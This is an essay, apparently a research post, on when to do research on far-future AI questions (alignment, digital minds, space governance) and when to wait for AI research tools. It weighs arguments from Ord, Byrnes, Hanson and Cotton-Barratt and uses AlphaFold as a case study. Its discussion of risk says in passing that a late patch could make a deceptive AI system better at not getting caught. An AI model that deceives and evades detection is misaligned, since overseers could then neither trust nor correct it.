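Ord allows for some early research on particular risks. People may need it to find out whether a risk is credible and which parts deserve attention. It can make a subject respectable enough to attract mainstream academics, who will then do far more work than the pioneers could. It also helps with raising money and recruiting, since a movement would find it extremely hard to keep going if everything stayed abstract for years. In each case, Ord values the early research for its effect on course setting, self-improvement or growth, and the answers themselves could still come later.

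A reader who replied to the Global Priorities Project version of the essay on the EA Forum thought that this undersold direct work. The reader argued that doing interesting research attracts people who want to do research, while only talking about it attracts people who like to talk. Concrete work also teaches things that theorising can't, much as programmers learn by trying a small version before planning a large one. And a movement may disband or lose interest before the supposedly better moment comes. Since somebody has to do the work eventually, the reader didn't think it wasteful to try some of it early and publish the results.

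The case for early research is strongest where nobody yet knows what progress on a question would look like. Ten researchers who spend a year on the welfare of digital minds may learn which parts can be resolved by argument and which need experiments, which would help whoever takes over, human or AI. The case is weaker for the tenth year of the same work.

Under logarithmic returns, early work is worth more only when it leads to more or better work later. Another reader suggested that early researchers contribute more because they do a larger share of the total. Someone replied that they also take the easiest problems and leave harder ones for everyone else, so the two effects should cancel out. They do here, because an extra researcher-year adds one year to the total at the time of need whether it's done in 2026 or 2030.

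In *Broad Timelines*, Ord writes that AI safety and governance are probably more neglected now than they will be later, which makes direct work on them more valuable now. But this applies only to decisions made while the total amount of work is still small.

### What a late start can't buy

In *"Endgame safety" for AGI*, Byrnes argues against relying on endgame safety, the work that people do in the last moments before, or even after, someone is running AGI algorithms that could get irreversibly out of control. Some people want to move resources from today's safety research to this later work because the researchers doing it will know more about AGI. Byrnes accepts that some work has to happen then, such as checking each line of an AGI's source code for bugs, which nobody can do until the code exists. But he thinks the late researchers will be much worse placed than today's in other ways.

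They will be in a hurry, because if they don't deploy AGI soon, someone less careful probably will. They also can't make up for lost years by hiring. Byrnes expects conceptual research in particular to take years of calendar time, and refers readers to the alignment researcher Nate Soares. *How to parallelize inherently serial theory work*, a question posted on the forum LessWrong, repeats two of Soares's examples of such work: Einstein's general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's simplification of algebraic geometry. Soares says such work seems to need a researcher to retreat "to a mountain lair for a handful of years".

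Even when the concepts are ready, it takes time for other people to accept them, because researchers must refine the arguments, gather evidence and work out how to teach the ideas. Byrnes points to evolution and plate tectonics, where general acceptance seems to have required some of the holdouts to die and a new generation to replace them. If safety turns out to depend on complicated software tools, engineers will also need time to design, build and debug them. A field that expands suddenly has to hire people who know less or who need long training. Spending on research and teaching now, he says, increases the number of people who will be ready when the endgame comes.

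Early findings can also influence which kind of AI gets built. Byrnes mentions differential technological development, the policy of advancing safer technologies ahead of more dangerous ones. Once one route to AGI is widely known and nearly complete, a safer approach would struggle to catch up. Researchers who find late that the whole design is wrong may have no time to start again. They may instead apply a patch that hides the fault, such as one that makes a deceptive system better at not getting caught. Faster research doesn't help if the discovery comes after developers have chosen a design. This is a strong reason to work on alignment early. It may also be one for studying digital minds early, if researchers could identify designs that are likely to suffer while companies are still choosing. The argument doesn't apply to theories of how to share out galaxies, which wouldn't help anyone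 decide which AI to build.

Byrnes also replies to people who want the endgame to come sooner so that the most productive research can begin. He says that bringing it forward by some number of years is basically like having every safety researcher hibernate for that long and then go back to work. It would be strictly better for them to work during those years and carry on afterwards, since working now doesn't prevent anyone from working later. This defeats the case for rushing to AGI and the case for sitting idle. It is a weaker reply to the obsolescence argument, whose supporters want researchers to spend the intervening years on more urgent questions.

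A sympathetic reader responded to his essay with a partial concession. The reader thought that if machine learning had stayed at its 2007 level for fifty years, alignment researchers would at some point have stopped making progress, because they need real systems to test ideas on. But the reader believed the field was still very far from that limit.

In later comments on the EA Forum, Byrnes considers a more careful version of waiting, in which people start when the time left before AGI equals the time they need to prepare. He calls this a terrible model, because nobody will know either number until it is too late. He doesn't expect today's language models to become AGI, and he guesses that a different kind of AI might reach AGI within two years of first doing obviously impressive things. If a question needs six years of work and the signs appear two years before AGI, anyone who waits for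 them starts four years late. Byrnes himself starts much sooner. When the AI researcher Yann LeCun published a plan for a new type of AI in 2022, Byrnes wrote a reply arguing that it had an unsolved alignment problem. He has worked on that problem since, on the off chance that LeCun's programme leads to AGI.

### Money keeps, but a researcher's year doesn't

The economist Robin Hanson sees much less reason to hurry. In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022), he expects AI to improve gradually, with many competing suppliers, and expects people to deal with most problems as they appear. If a taxi firm's scheduling AI stopped sending cars to waiting passengers, the firm would soon notice and replace it. Hanson doubts it's worth putting much effort into planning how to control AI before anyone has seen in detail how it does the tasks where losing control would matter. He says such details have usually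 been the key to controlling earlier systems. Meanwhile, people who invest their money instead of spending it on analysis now will have far more to spend on analysis later.

Hanson had made a similar case in the comments on Wei Dai's *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk* (2019). Dai, who writes about AI and philosophy, had listed reasons to work on alignment urgently even without a sudden takeoff. One was that AI might take over most of the economy too fast for humans to solve alignment in time, even if the takeover was gradual by the AI's standards. Hanson replied that if people will know much more later, and can trade today's resources for many more, they should be strongly tempted to wait. He said that solving a problem depends mostly on the total resources people devote to it, and less on time. He wanted a few people to track the issue so they could warn everyone else.

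Dai answered that saving for later might suit money but doesn't suit researchers. A researcher who stays away from alignment this year doesn't cause an extra researcher to appear in ten years, so that year of alignment work is lost. A funder can save money, but when the warning signs are clear, plenty of other money will arrive too, and qualified people will still be hard to find. Hanson objected that there is nothing to debate unless people can reallocate something. Dai agreed that researchers and money could go to another good cause today, but that is different from saving them for later.

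Where money is concerned, better tools favour Hanson's side of this exchange. If AI can do the research, a funder no longer has to find qualified people for all of it. Suppose a million dollars pays for five researcher-years today, and the tools cut the price a hundredfold in five years. The same million would then buy the equivalent of 500 researcher-years. Interest at 3 per cent would add only another 16 per cent, so nearly all the gain comes from cheaper research. For a question that can wait, this is a good reason to save the money, provided the funder could still put it to good use if the tools turned out worse than expected. Dai's point about the other money still holds, because everyone else will also be paying the lower price.

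A researcher can't save her time for later in this way, but she can use some of it to build resources that last. Ord notes that general-purpose resources, such as money, political influence and earning potential, suffer little from nearsightedness because people can apply them to whatever turns out to matter. If she spends the year learning a useful skill or earning money to give away, part of the year's value will remain in 2031.

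Several commenters on Dai's post also doubted that total resources matter so much more than time. One observed that some sciences had received a thousand times the resources without progressing a thousand times as fast, perhaps because the easy discoveries were gone, because a few exceptional people do most of the important work, or because large fields find it hard to coordinate. Another compared alignment to general relativity, which fifty Einsteins wouldn't have invented fifty times as fast. A commenter thinking of software guessed that output equals time multiplied by the logarithm of the number of programmers, so going from 10 programmers to 1,000 would only triple the output. The same commenter made an exception for problems that one breakthrough would solve, as with public-key encryption. If many small teams look for the breakthrough independently, the chance of success rises roughly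 with the number of teams.

### Does faster thinking supply the missing time?

Einstein and Grothendieck thought at human speed, but AI researchers could think faster as well as being more numerous. Faster thinking can reduce the time a chain of reasoning takes, which adding researchers can't do.

For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), interviewers asked five researchers at leading AI companies to imagine that 30 digital copies replaced each employee, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, which makes 900 times as much thinking. To see what the speed contributes, suppose, with invented numbers, that a question needs 90 researcher-years of work that people can share out, then eight years of thinking that must be done in order, then two years of waiting for things like experiments, committees or elections.

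| Who does the research | Shared work | Thinking in order | Waiting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people | 9 years | 8 years | 2 years | 19 years |
| 9,000 people | 4 days | 8 years | 2 years | 10 years |
| 300 copies, 30 times as fast | 4 days | 3 months | 2 years | 2 years 3 months |

The 9,000 people and the 300 copies do the same amount of thinking per year, but the people need ten years and the copies need little more than two. At 30 times human speed, five years of work in a mountain lair would take two months. So the case for starting conceptual research early is weaker than Byrnes's analogies suggest, provided that AI becomes good at this kind of research before it is needed. If AI remains poor at it, thinking faster won't help much, and the original reason to start early still applies.

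The two years of waiting don't shrink at all. In AI research, much of the waiting is for experiments. The researchers Forethought interviewed thought that computing power for experiments would probably be a bottleneck even with abundant thinking. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Ryan Greenblatt and Eli Lifland imagine an AI company whose workforce becomes 50 times as large and 50 times as fast, with every member as good as the best human researchers, while its computing power stays the same. Their best guess is that it would make progress about 20 times as fast. That is a large gain, but it requires at least 2,500 times as much labour.

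The economist Phil Trammell explains the obstacle more fully in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), using the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, put them in place and test them, probably over several rounds. More chips let a company run more experiments side by side, but each experiment still contains computations that have to wait for earlier ones, and only advances such as faster chips shorten that wait.

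Trammell also doubts that a million AI researchers could all be useful at once. They would have to avoid repeating one another's work, learn from one another's results and combine what they found. AI systems have an advantage here because new copies can start with the same knowledge, without years of training, and can share their records. He thinks this could bring a large one-time increase in how many can work together. But copies of one model also tend to share its biases. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He doesn't conclude that such limits will necessarily delay an intelligence explosion. Researchers have barely studied how strong these limits are, and he proposes measuring them by giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed period.

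These estimates concern research on AI itself, which needs huge amounts of computing. A theory of space governance needs few experiments, so AI could do most of the research as fast as it can reason. The slow part would be getting governments and the public to get used to the idea and agree to it. If that takes four years, the idea has to exist at least four years before the decision, even if AI could produce it in the final week.

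Slow agreement among governments doesn't always call for work before the tools arrive. Suppose the tools come in 2031 and the decision in 2036. If AI takes three months to find a good rule and governments take four years to agree on it, they will finish in 2035, months before the decision. If agreement takes eight years, someone has to propose a rule worth discussing by 2028, and people will have to do much of the thinking themselves because the tools won't have arrived.

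## How can the timing of research be weighed against its returns?

One of the simplest models of when to start a job while the tools are improving comes from astronomers. In the late 1990s, the computing power that a given sum could buy was doubling every 18 months. *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, 1999) showed that an astronomer with a fixed budget and a very long calculation would sometimes finish sooner by waiting and then buying a faster computer.

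Suppose the calculation would take *N* months on a computer bought today. A computer bought after *s* months is 2^(s/18) times as fast, so:

```
finishing time  =  s + N / 2^(s/18)
```

At the start, each month of waiting shortens an *N*-month calculation by about *N*/26 months, where 26 is 18/ln 2. If the calculation would take less than 26 months today, a month's wait saves less than a month, so she should begin at once. If it would take longer, she should wait until better computers have brought it down to 26 months. A 60-month calculation reaches that point after 21.7 months. She then runs it for 26 months and finishes at month 47.7, about a year earlier than if she had started immediately.

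Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, called the same problem in space travel the "wait calculation". A faster ship that leaves later may overtake one that leaves now, and people who always expect this may never leave. The best departure date depends heavily on how fast ships improve. Kennedy assumed that speeds grow by 1.4 per cent a year, which put the earliest arrival at Barnard's Star, six light years away, about 700 years off. Heller (2017), in *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel*, found that the top speed of vehicles had doubled about every 15 years since the steam locomotive of 1804. If that continued, travellers facing a 100-year journey should wait 33 years and would arrive 55 years from now, but nobody should delay a journey of less than about 22 years. Kennedy thought it irrational to stay at home only because a later ship might make the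 trip pointless, since growth may change and leaving earlier may turn out better.

AI developers face the problem too, because a long training run ties them to the methods they had at the start. In *The longest training run*, Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) calculated how long a run should last if a developer wants the most from it by a fixed deadline. The answer was 3.6 years if only hardware improved, but 6.5 months if algorithms also improved and budgets grew. If developers could add newer chips during the run, the best length rose to 10.2 months, because they no longer had to wait for those chips before starting. Epoch AI, the research organisation that published the analysis, has since put the limit at about nine months and projects that the largest runs will reach it around 2027.

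### Research can change tools halfway

Unlike a ship, which keeps the engine it left with, researchers can switch to better tools partway through and keep what they have already found. Suppose a question would take a researcher 60 months by hand, and her tools improve at the same rate as the astronomer's computers. If she works by hand for the 21.7 months that the astronomer spends at the beach, she has 38.3 months of work by hand left. She then switches to tools that are 2.3 times as fast and finishes in another 16.6 months.

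| What the researcher does | Month in which she finishes |
|---|---|
| Starts now and never changes tools | 60 |
| Waits 21.7 months, then starts | 47.7 |
| Starts now and changes tools once, after 21.7 months | 38.3 |
| Starts now and adopts every improvement as it comes | 31.1 |

As long as researchers can switch to better tools without any loss, starting early never delays the answer. The waiting calculation is therefore not by itself a reason to postpone work on a far-future question.

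The reason to postpone is that the researcher could use the time for something else. Doing the work by hand takes her 21.7 months and saves her 9.4 months of work with the later tools. If those tools were a hundred times as fast, doing the work by hand would save her less than a week. That wouldn't justify nearly two years of work unless she had nothing better to do.

The opportunity cost of working on a question now is the value of the best alternative, which here depends on how much AI will speed up each task. Suppose a researcher has to answer two questions, each of which takes a year by hand. A year from now, AI will be able to do one of them a hundred times as fast and the other only twice as fast. She needs 18 months in total if she starts with the one that AI will speed up most, but little more than 12 if she starts with the other. If AI were going to speed up both equally, the order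 would make no difference. So she can't decide what to postpone just by expecting all research to get faster. She also needs to know which work will speed up most and which answers people need first.

The calculation also assumes that an earlier finish is always better, which often isn't true of far-future questions. Suppose nobody needs the answer to the 60-month question for ten years. If her tools kept doubling in speed every 18 months, she could begin less than three weeks before the deadline. If they doubled once and then stalled, she would have to begin 30 months before it, and if they never improved, 60 months. Kennedy's warning about changing growth rates applies with more force here, because a researcher who wrongly counts on needing only three weeks will finish too late to inform the decision. Still, she could spend the first five years on something else without relying on better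 tools, provided that 60 months is a sound estimate and she can do the work in one stretch.

### The value of work if AI comes soon or later

Finishing dates don't show which of two projects is worth more. Cotton-Barratt (2015), then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, compared projects by value in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*. He asked how AI safety researchers should divide their effort between a scenario in which roughly human-level AI would arrive within 20 years (S, for "soon") and one in which it would arrive in 20 to 70 years (L, for "later").

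The two called for different work. If AI came soon, researchers would need direct solutions, perhaps ones that relied on assumptions about what kind of AI people would build. If it came later, they would have time to recruit others and look for a more general approach. Cotton-Barratt compared the value of one extra unit of work on each:

```
v(S)     p(S)     n(S)     r(L)
----  =  ----  ×  ----  ×  ----
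v(L)     p(L)     n(L)     r(S)
```

- *v* is the value of one extra unit of work done now.
- *p* is the probability that people will face that version of the problem.
- *n* is how relevant today's work will prove, allowing for nearsightedness, the difficulty of seeing distant problems clearly.
- *r* is the total of relevant resources that people will have put into the problem by the time they need a solution.

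The last fraction has L in the numerator because extra work counts for less where more work will be done. Cotton-Barratt derives this from ignorance about how hard the problem is. If a solution might take anywhere from 10 to 10,000 researcher-years, and we have no idea where in that range it lies, each doubling of the total work has about the same chance of being the one that solves the problem. This gives the logarithmic returns described in earlier sections, so one more unit of work is worth about 1/*r*.

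He then collected estimates from researchers at the institute. The median ratio of probabilities was 0.22, meaning that they thought AI was between four and five times as likely to come later as soon. The median for relevance was 1.5 in favour of soon, and the median for resources was 10, because people would have decades longer to work on the later problem. Multiplying them gives:

```
0.22 × 1.5 × 10  =  3.3
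```

An extra unit of work aimed at the less likely case was thus worth about three times as much.

This direct model assumes that work done today has no effect on how much work others do later, which Cotton-Barratt himself found particularly questionable. Early researchers attract students, colleagues and money. He therefore built a growth model with the opposite assumption, that the total work on each problem grows in proportion to what people have already done. Someone who adds 1 per cent to the work so far then makes the total 1 per cent larger at every later date. Under logarithmic returns, an extra 1 per cent adds the same benefit whether the total is 100 researcher-years or 100,000, so it no longer matters how long people have before they need the solution. The size of the field today matters instead, because it is easier to add 1 per cent to a small field. The researchers' median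 estimate was that the later problem had received three times as much past work:

```
0.22 × 3  =  0.66
```

On this model, work on the later problem was worth about half as much again as work on the soon one.

The models differ in how a piece of research affects later work. In the direct model, it is a small part of a total that grows without it, and that total ends up ten times as large in the later case as in the soon case. In the growth model, it attracts more research and keeps its share of the total. Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between them. The growth model is biased towards the later problem because the field in it never stops expanding, and the direct model is biased towards the soon problem because it leaves out the further research that work attracts. He concluded that neither kind of work was better by several orders of magnitude, and that the results weakly favoured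 more attention to the soon case.

The individual estimates varied too widely to support a stronger conclusion. The ratio of resources ranged from 1.4 to 30 and the ratio of probabilities from 0.17 to 1.7. The direct model gives 0.12 with the lowest estimate for every term and 153 with the highest. Cotton-Barratt also warned that a different assumption about returns could change the conclusions substantially.

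For far-future questions, the choice of model depends on what will limit research once AI can do it. The amount of AI labour available in 2032 will depend on chips and prices, and an extra researcher in 2026 will hardly change it. If AI labour is the limit, the direct model fits better, and a year of today's work on such a question will be a tiny part of the total. If AI labour is plentiful but few people think of using it to study digital minds, the growth model fits better, because a researcher who doubles the number of people interested may double the amount of AI work done on the subject.

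### The same sums with forecasts from 2026

The numbers from 2015 come from a handful of people, and they are now out of date because fewer than nine of the 20 years that counted as "soon" remain. Cotton-Barratt's formula is still useful, and he invites readers to move the boundary between soon and later. For example, one can keep his other medians and replace only the ratio of probabilities.

Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (March 2026) contains two forecasts that can be used to weigh the timing of research against its returns. Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five. By transformative AI he means, roughly, AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that doubles the pace of science and technology. He also reports a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, for when AI will be at least as good as the top human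 experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo gives a 28 per cent chance that this happens during the current US presidential term, 35 per cent during the next, 13 per cent during the one after and 24 per cent after that.

| Forecast and boundary between soon and later | *p*(S)/*p*(L) | Direct model | Growth model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute's median in 2015, boundary after 20 years | 0.22 | 3.3 | 0.66 |
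| Ord in 2026, boundary after five years | 0.25 | 3.8 | 0.75 |
| Ord in 2026, boundary at his median of 2038 | 1 | 15 | 3 |
| Kokotajlo in 2026, boundary at January 2033 | 1.7 | 26 | 5.1 |

Ord now considers AI within five years about as likely, relative to later arrival, as the institute's researchers considered AI within 20 years in 2015. With the other medians fixed, the growth model favours work on the case where AI arrives soon once the probability of that case passes 25 per cent, while the direct model favours it from about 6 per cent.

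But the other medians have surely moved as well. In 2015 few people worked on AI that might come soon, whereas most safety researchers now do. If the soon case has received three times as much past work as the later one, the ratio of 3 becomes one third, and even Kokotajlo's forecast gives only 0.57 on the growth model. Anyone who repeats the exercise should therefore estimate all the terms again for the particular question, since far more people work on aligning the next generation of models than on the welfare of digital minds.

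Cotton-Barratt also assumed that averting a catastrophe is equally good whenever it happens. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, the Forethought note from January 2026, lets the value of success vary with when AI arrives. It separates work to prevent an AI takeover from work to improve the future if no takeover happens. Most research on space governance or digital minds is of the second kind. Such work helps only if people avoid a takeover, which is more likely, according to the note, when AI takes longer to arrive. The note therefore tentatively advises people who want to improve the future to plan for AI research becoming fully automated in ten years or more, perhaps around 2045. It leaves open whether they could achieve more or less in that case than if automation came sooner.

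If that is right, much of the value of far-future research lies in the cases where there is the most time left to do it. In those cases there is less reason to hurry to any single answer, but research that starts early has plenty of time to attract other researchers.

### When to spend the money

Funders can save, as Hanson pointed out in his exchange with Dai, so they have to decide how much to spend each year. In 2022, two researchers modeled this choice for funders of work to make AGI go well. In their model, a single funder controls all the money and can spend it on research or on influence, which means some control over how people develop AGI. Unspent money earns a return.

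In the model, research and influence are stocks that spending adds to, with diminishing returns, and that shrink over time. Research loses relevance as AI changes, and the modellers assumed a loss of about 3 per cent a year, so that half of it is gone after 23 years. They expected influence to fade much faster, with a half-life of under three years, because the companies the funder knows may lose their lead. The two stocks together determine how prepared the world is. As preparedness increases, the chance that AGI goes well rises slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again. The program searches for the spending plan that gives the best chance overall, weighting each possible year of AGI's arrival by its probability.

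In most cases, the best plan for the 2020s was to spend between 5 and 35 per cent of the capital each year. The modellers estimated that funders were then spending at most 3 per cent. The best rate was highest if AGI had an even chance of arriving by 2030 and was hard to make safe. If it was just as hard to make safe but had an even chance of arriving by 2050 instead, the rate fell to about 6 per cent. In most cases, the best plan did only 5 to 15 per cent better than spending just the returns on the capital.

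The modellers acknowledged many limits. Their program has about 40 inputs, most of them guesses, and it assumes that the returns to spending stay constant over time and that nothing the funder does changes when AGI arrives. More than half of the wealth behind their estimate of available capital belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose company FTX collapsed in November 2022. The model's smooth growth rates don't capture the risk of losing savings in this way.

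The model leaves out research by everyone except the funder. The modellers considered this its biggest weakness, and it is the most important omission for the obsolescence argument. They reasoned that leaving outsiders out does no harm if they do little research, and that the funder's schedule doesn't matter if they do a great deal. People who want to postpone far-future questions expect the second case, with AI doing the outsiders' work.

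The model also does not include a steady fall in the price of research. It has an optional "fire alarm", a last period in which the funder knows that AGI is near and can spend quickly. The modellers assumed very poor returns in this period because they expected panic, secrecy and a shortage of people with access to the systems. Doubling the research budget would produce less than 4 per cent more research, against 23 per cent in normal times. Someone who expects AI systems that can do good research before AGI would assume nearly the opposite, and the modellers suggest raising the returns in that case. The model's high spending rates are therefore evidence against hoarding money for alignment when AGI may be close. They provide little evidence about space governance, where both the tools and the time to use them may come later.

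### A mix of short and long projects

Ord warns against two ways of misusing a range as wide as his 3 to 100 years. One is to pick the most convenient date, as a government minister might, arguing that no expert can rule it out. Ord compares this to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20 per cent chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. The other is to wait for the uncertainty to clear. Ord thinks this is unlikely to happen before the events arrive, when only crude responses will be left.

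Toby Ord wants people to prepare for several dates at once, and he thinks people working on AI risk may be neglecting projects that need five years or more. He once thought it was too late to write another book, since a book takes about five years to plan, write, publish and have an effect. But with a one-in-five chance of transformative AI in that time, the book keeps 80 per cent of its expected value. Ord guesses that when somebody's best option would take five to ten years to produce results, it is still the best about half the time after allowing for AI's arrival. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026) summarises a July 2026 interview in which he put the loss for a five-year project at 20 or even 50 per cent, which a project with ten times the impact would easily outweigh.

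Ord's loss applies to projects that must have their effect before AI transforms the world, such as a book meant to persuade today's governments. A theory of how to share out galaxies can come later, so the discount for AI help described earlier applies to it instead. Both may apply to a book on the treatment of digital minds, since those minds could arrive with the transformation.

Suppose that preparing for AI within five years and preparing for later AI are equally valuable, that today's work is equally relevant to both, and that returns are logarithmic. Ord's odds of one to four then imply that the later case should have received four times as much work as the early one by the time each is needed. But the later case will go on receiving work for decades. If it will end up with ten times as much anyway, as the institute's researchers guessed in 2015, then today's direct research should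 go to the early case until the gap narrows, rather than four fifths of today's researchers working on the later one.

Projects that grow over time or take years are an exception, because later work can't make up for a late start. Ord's examples include founding a research field, training students and rising to a senior post in government. When he first met Allan Dafoe ten years ago, he didn't know what Dafoe meant by "AI governance". Dafoe was trying to found that field, which now has hundreds of practitioners. By this reasoning, a group that cares about digital minds in 2045 might now do better to establish the subject at a few universities than to draft rules for them.

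There is still a case for favouring work that assumes AGI will come early. The Forethought note observes that direct work aimed at an early AGI also builds a research community, which can turn to other problems if AGI comes late. A ten-year project, by contrast, may have no results if AGI comes in three. Wiblin reports that Ord accepts that early-date work has special advantages, because it is more concrete and more neglected. Ord thinks governments do too little of it, but he worries that people who specialise in AI risk may have gone beyond insuring against an early arrival and started betting on it.

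Ord doesn't ask each person to prepare for every date when advanced AI might arrive. People who can achieve something now should keep doing it, and those with a rare chance to build an institution over a decade shouldn't give it up because AI might come first. Some of them will see AI overtake years of their work and feel foolish, but Ord argues that feeling like a "chump" doesn't show that the decision was wrong given what they knew at the time.

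## Do better tools replace earlier research or build on it?

Most of the calculations so far add years of human work to years of AI work as if they were interchangeable. On that assumption, early research becomes a tiny share of the total as soon as AI starts contributing. But early research might also make each hour of AI work more productive, in which case its value would grow with the amount of AI work.

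The 2025 forum post *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* describes both possibilities for alignment. In the additive model, solving the problem takes a certain amount of research. People do some of it and AI does more, and all that matters is whether the total is large enough. In the multiplicative model, people come to supervise AI much as a professor supervises graduate students, and the results depend on how well they direct and judge its work. The post suggests that expertise people build today would then be worth ten times as much later, though the figure is only illustrative.

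### One more year by hand

Suppose people have put 10 researcher-years into a question and AI will later add the equivalent of 1,000. If the work simply adds up, an eleventh year of human research raises the total from 1,010 to 1,011.

Now suppose that the AI's output is proportional to how well people understand the question, and that the eleventh year improves their understanding by a tenth. The AI then does 1,100 years' worth of research instead of 1,000, and the total rises by 10 per cent, to 1,111. An eleventh year would also have added 10 per cent without AI. Under logarithmic returns, the prospect of AI help therefore doesn't reduce the value of working now.

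One reader of the post doubted that AI would need a "grad supervisor" for long. If human direction limits only the first 100 of the AI's 1,000 years of work, the eleventh year of research by hand adds 10 years' worth of AI output, plus that year's own work.

| Effect of the eleventh year on the AI's work | Total with 10 years by hand | Total with 11 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (additive) | 1,010 | 1,011 | 0.1% |
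| First tenth becomes 10% more productive | 1,010 | 1,021 | 1.1% |
| All of it becomes 10% more productive (multiplicative) | 1,010 | 1,111 | 10% |

So even a short period of dependence on people makes the extra year worth about eleven times as much as in the additive case. It also changes which futures the value of early work comes from. In Ord's calculation, nearly all the remaining value came from futures in which AI help fails to arrive. At a 90 per cent chance of help, the extra year keeps 11 per cent of its value in the additive case and 20 per cent in the middle row, and about half of the value in the middle row comes from futures in which help does arrive.

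### What early work could pass on

Early researchers can pass on a sense of what a good answer looks like. It is easier to hire someone for a job you know how to do well, and a reader of *Which questions can’t we punt?* thought the same might be true of giving a job to AI. Another reader, replying to the post on the two models, found language models useful only for questions whose answers he almost knew already. On other questions, he couldn't tell the right answer from the convincing wrong ones that usually came first.

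This benefit disappears if AI becomes better than people at judging research, or if a newcomer with AI help can learn to judge it in a few weeks. The experts could also do harm if they use the wrong standard and so reject good answers.

Early work also supplies examples for training AI. In *AI Tools for Existential Security*, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025) advise people who want to speed up automation in a field to collect working notes and conversations for this purpose, and to define tests of whether AI does a task well. A good test can be especially useful because developers can use it to improve a system by automated trial and error. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, did this with AlphaGo, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself.

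One critic of the proposal thought collecting old drafts could wait, since hardly anyone deletes them and organisations could assemble them when needed. That seems right, but the research has to be done before there are any drafts or notes to collect. A more serious problem is that examples pass on their authors' mistakes. They may also make little difference to a general-purpose model that has already learned from vast amounts of other text.

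Conceptual work could stay useful for longer if AI can do research within a given framework before it can devise a new one. For example, a chatbot's welfare might belong to the underlying model, to each running copy or to the character that the chatbot plays, and much of the later research would depend on which. *Which questions can’t we punt?* therefore keeps the question of what would have moral interests among those to research now, but postpones the question of exactly how companies should respond to a system's reports about itself.

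But a bad concept would mislead the AI's research too. If the eleventh year by hand made the AI's 1,000 years 1 per cent less useful, the total would fall from 1,010 to 1,001. Conceptual work is also slow and hard to evaluate, as one sceptical reader pointed out, so people may not know whether their concepts are good. And if AI learns to devise good concepts at about the same time as it learns to use them, the early work will add little to its research.

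Finally, researchers learn from the work. Asked about this, the person who wrote the post on the two models thought that today's safety research matters both for its results and for the people it trains. Trained people are useful later only if they are still in the field and have some say over what the AI studies. Ten experts on digital minds won't make later AI research any more productive if the companies with the best systems never consult them. As with other investments in growth and skill, the gain lasts only as long as AI needs human direction.

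### Protein structures and AlphaFold

In structural biology, AI has both replaced earlier work and depended on it. Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into particular shapes, which help explain what the proteins do. Finding one of these shapes by experiment used to take months or years, according to *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021). By 2021, biologists had found the structures of around 100,000 different proteins and shared them through the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that opened in 1971. Reproducing the archive's contents would cost around 19 billion dollars, according to *PDBe and PDBe‐KB*, an account of its European branch.

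Jumper and his colleagues at DeepMind trained AlphaFold for about 11 days on structures that the archive had released by the end of April 2018. In 2020 they entered it in CASP, a competition in which teams predict structures that experimenters have found but not yet made public. AlphaFold's median error in the position of a protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method. AlphaFold can now predict the structure of a medium-sized protein in about a minute on a single graphics chip.

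By 2022, AlphaFold's public database held 214 million predicted protein structures. According to *The transformative impact of AI-enabled AlphaFold 3*, the share of amino acids in human proteins with a known or predicted structure rose from 48 to 76 per cent, and the number of human proteins with no structural information fell from 5,027 to 29.

The tool also made one laborious experimental step largely unnecessary. Biologists can work out a protein's structure by firing X-rays at a crystal of it, but they need the phase of the scattered waves, which their detectors don't record. They can recover the phase through further experiments, or calculate it if they have a model that closely resembles the protein. *AlphaFold two years on* (Kovalevskiy, Mateos-Garcia and Tunyasuvunakool, 2024) describes a test on 215 recent structures for which biologists had needed the further experiments. With AlphaFold's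 predictions as models, the calculation worked for 208 of them. That paper came from Google DeepMind, but *The success rate of processed predicted models in molecular replacement* (Keegan, Simpkin and Rigden, 2024) reports a similar result from other institutions. AlphaFold and other computational approaches left only 3 per cent of a large set of such structures unsolved.

Experimental work as a whole didn't shrink, however. Biologists deposited 14,573 structures in the Protein Data Bank in 2021 and 19,322 in 2024 (wwPDB, *Statistics For PDB Structures That Are Deposited And Processed By Year*), then 20,974 in 2025 (RCSB PDB, *Data Deposition/Biocuration Services and Archive Management*). wwPDB, the consortium that runs the archive, partly credits AI modelling for the 2025 record, along with better microscopes and faster crystallography (*20,000 Structures Deposited to the PDB in 2025*, 2025).

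Experiments are also still needed where the predictions are weak. *Resurgence of magnetic resonance techniques in the era of AlphaFold* lists membrane proteins and proteins that can take several shapes as examples, and it mentions cases in which a high-confidence prediction did not match the experiment.

If crystallographers had stopped work in 1990 to wait for a computer that could predict protein structures, AlphaFold would have had far less training data. That supports the multiplicative model. But AlphaFold may not have needed every structure, and one group has tested how many it needed.

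*OpenFold* (Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues, 2024) rebuilt AlphaFold 2 and trained it on smaller and smaller samples of the roughly 132,000 protein chains available. It scored the predictions from 0 to 1 by how well they agreed with experiment. With the full set, the score peaked at 0.83. With 10,000 chains, or 7.6 per cent of the data, it passed 0.81 after a short training run. Even 1,000 chains gave 0.64, slightly more than the first AlphaFold's median of 0.62 in a 2018 structure-prediction competition, after training on over 100,000 chains. The two scores come from different sets of proteins, but they suggest that a better design made up for most of the missing data.

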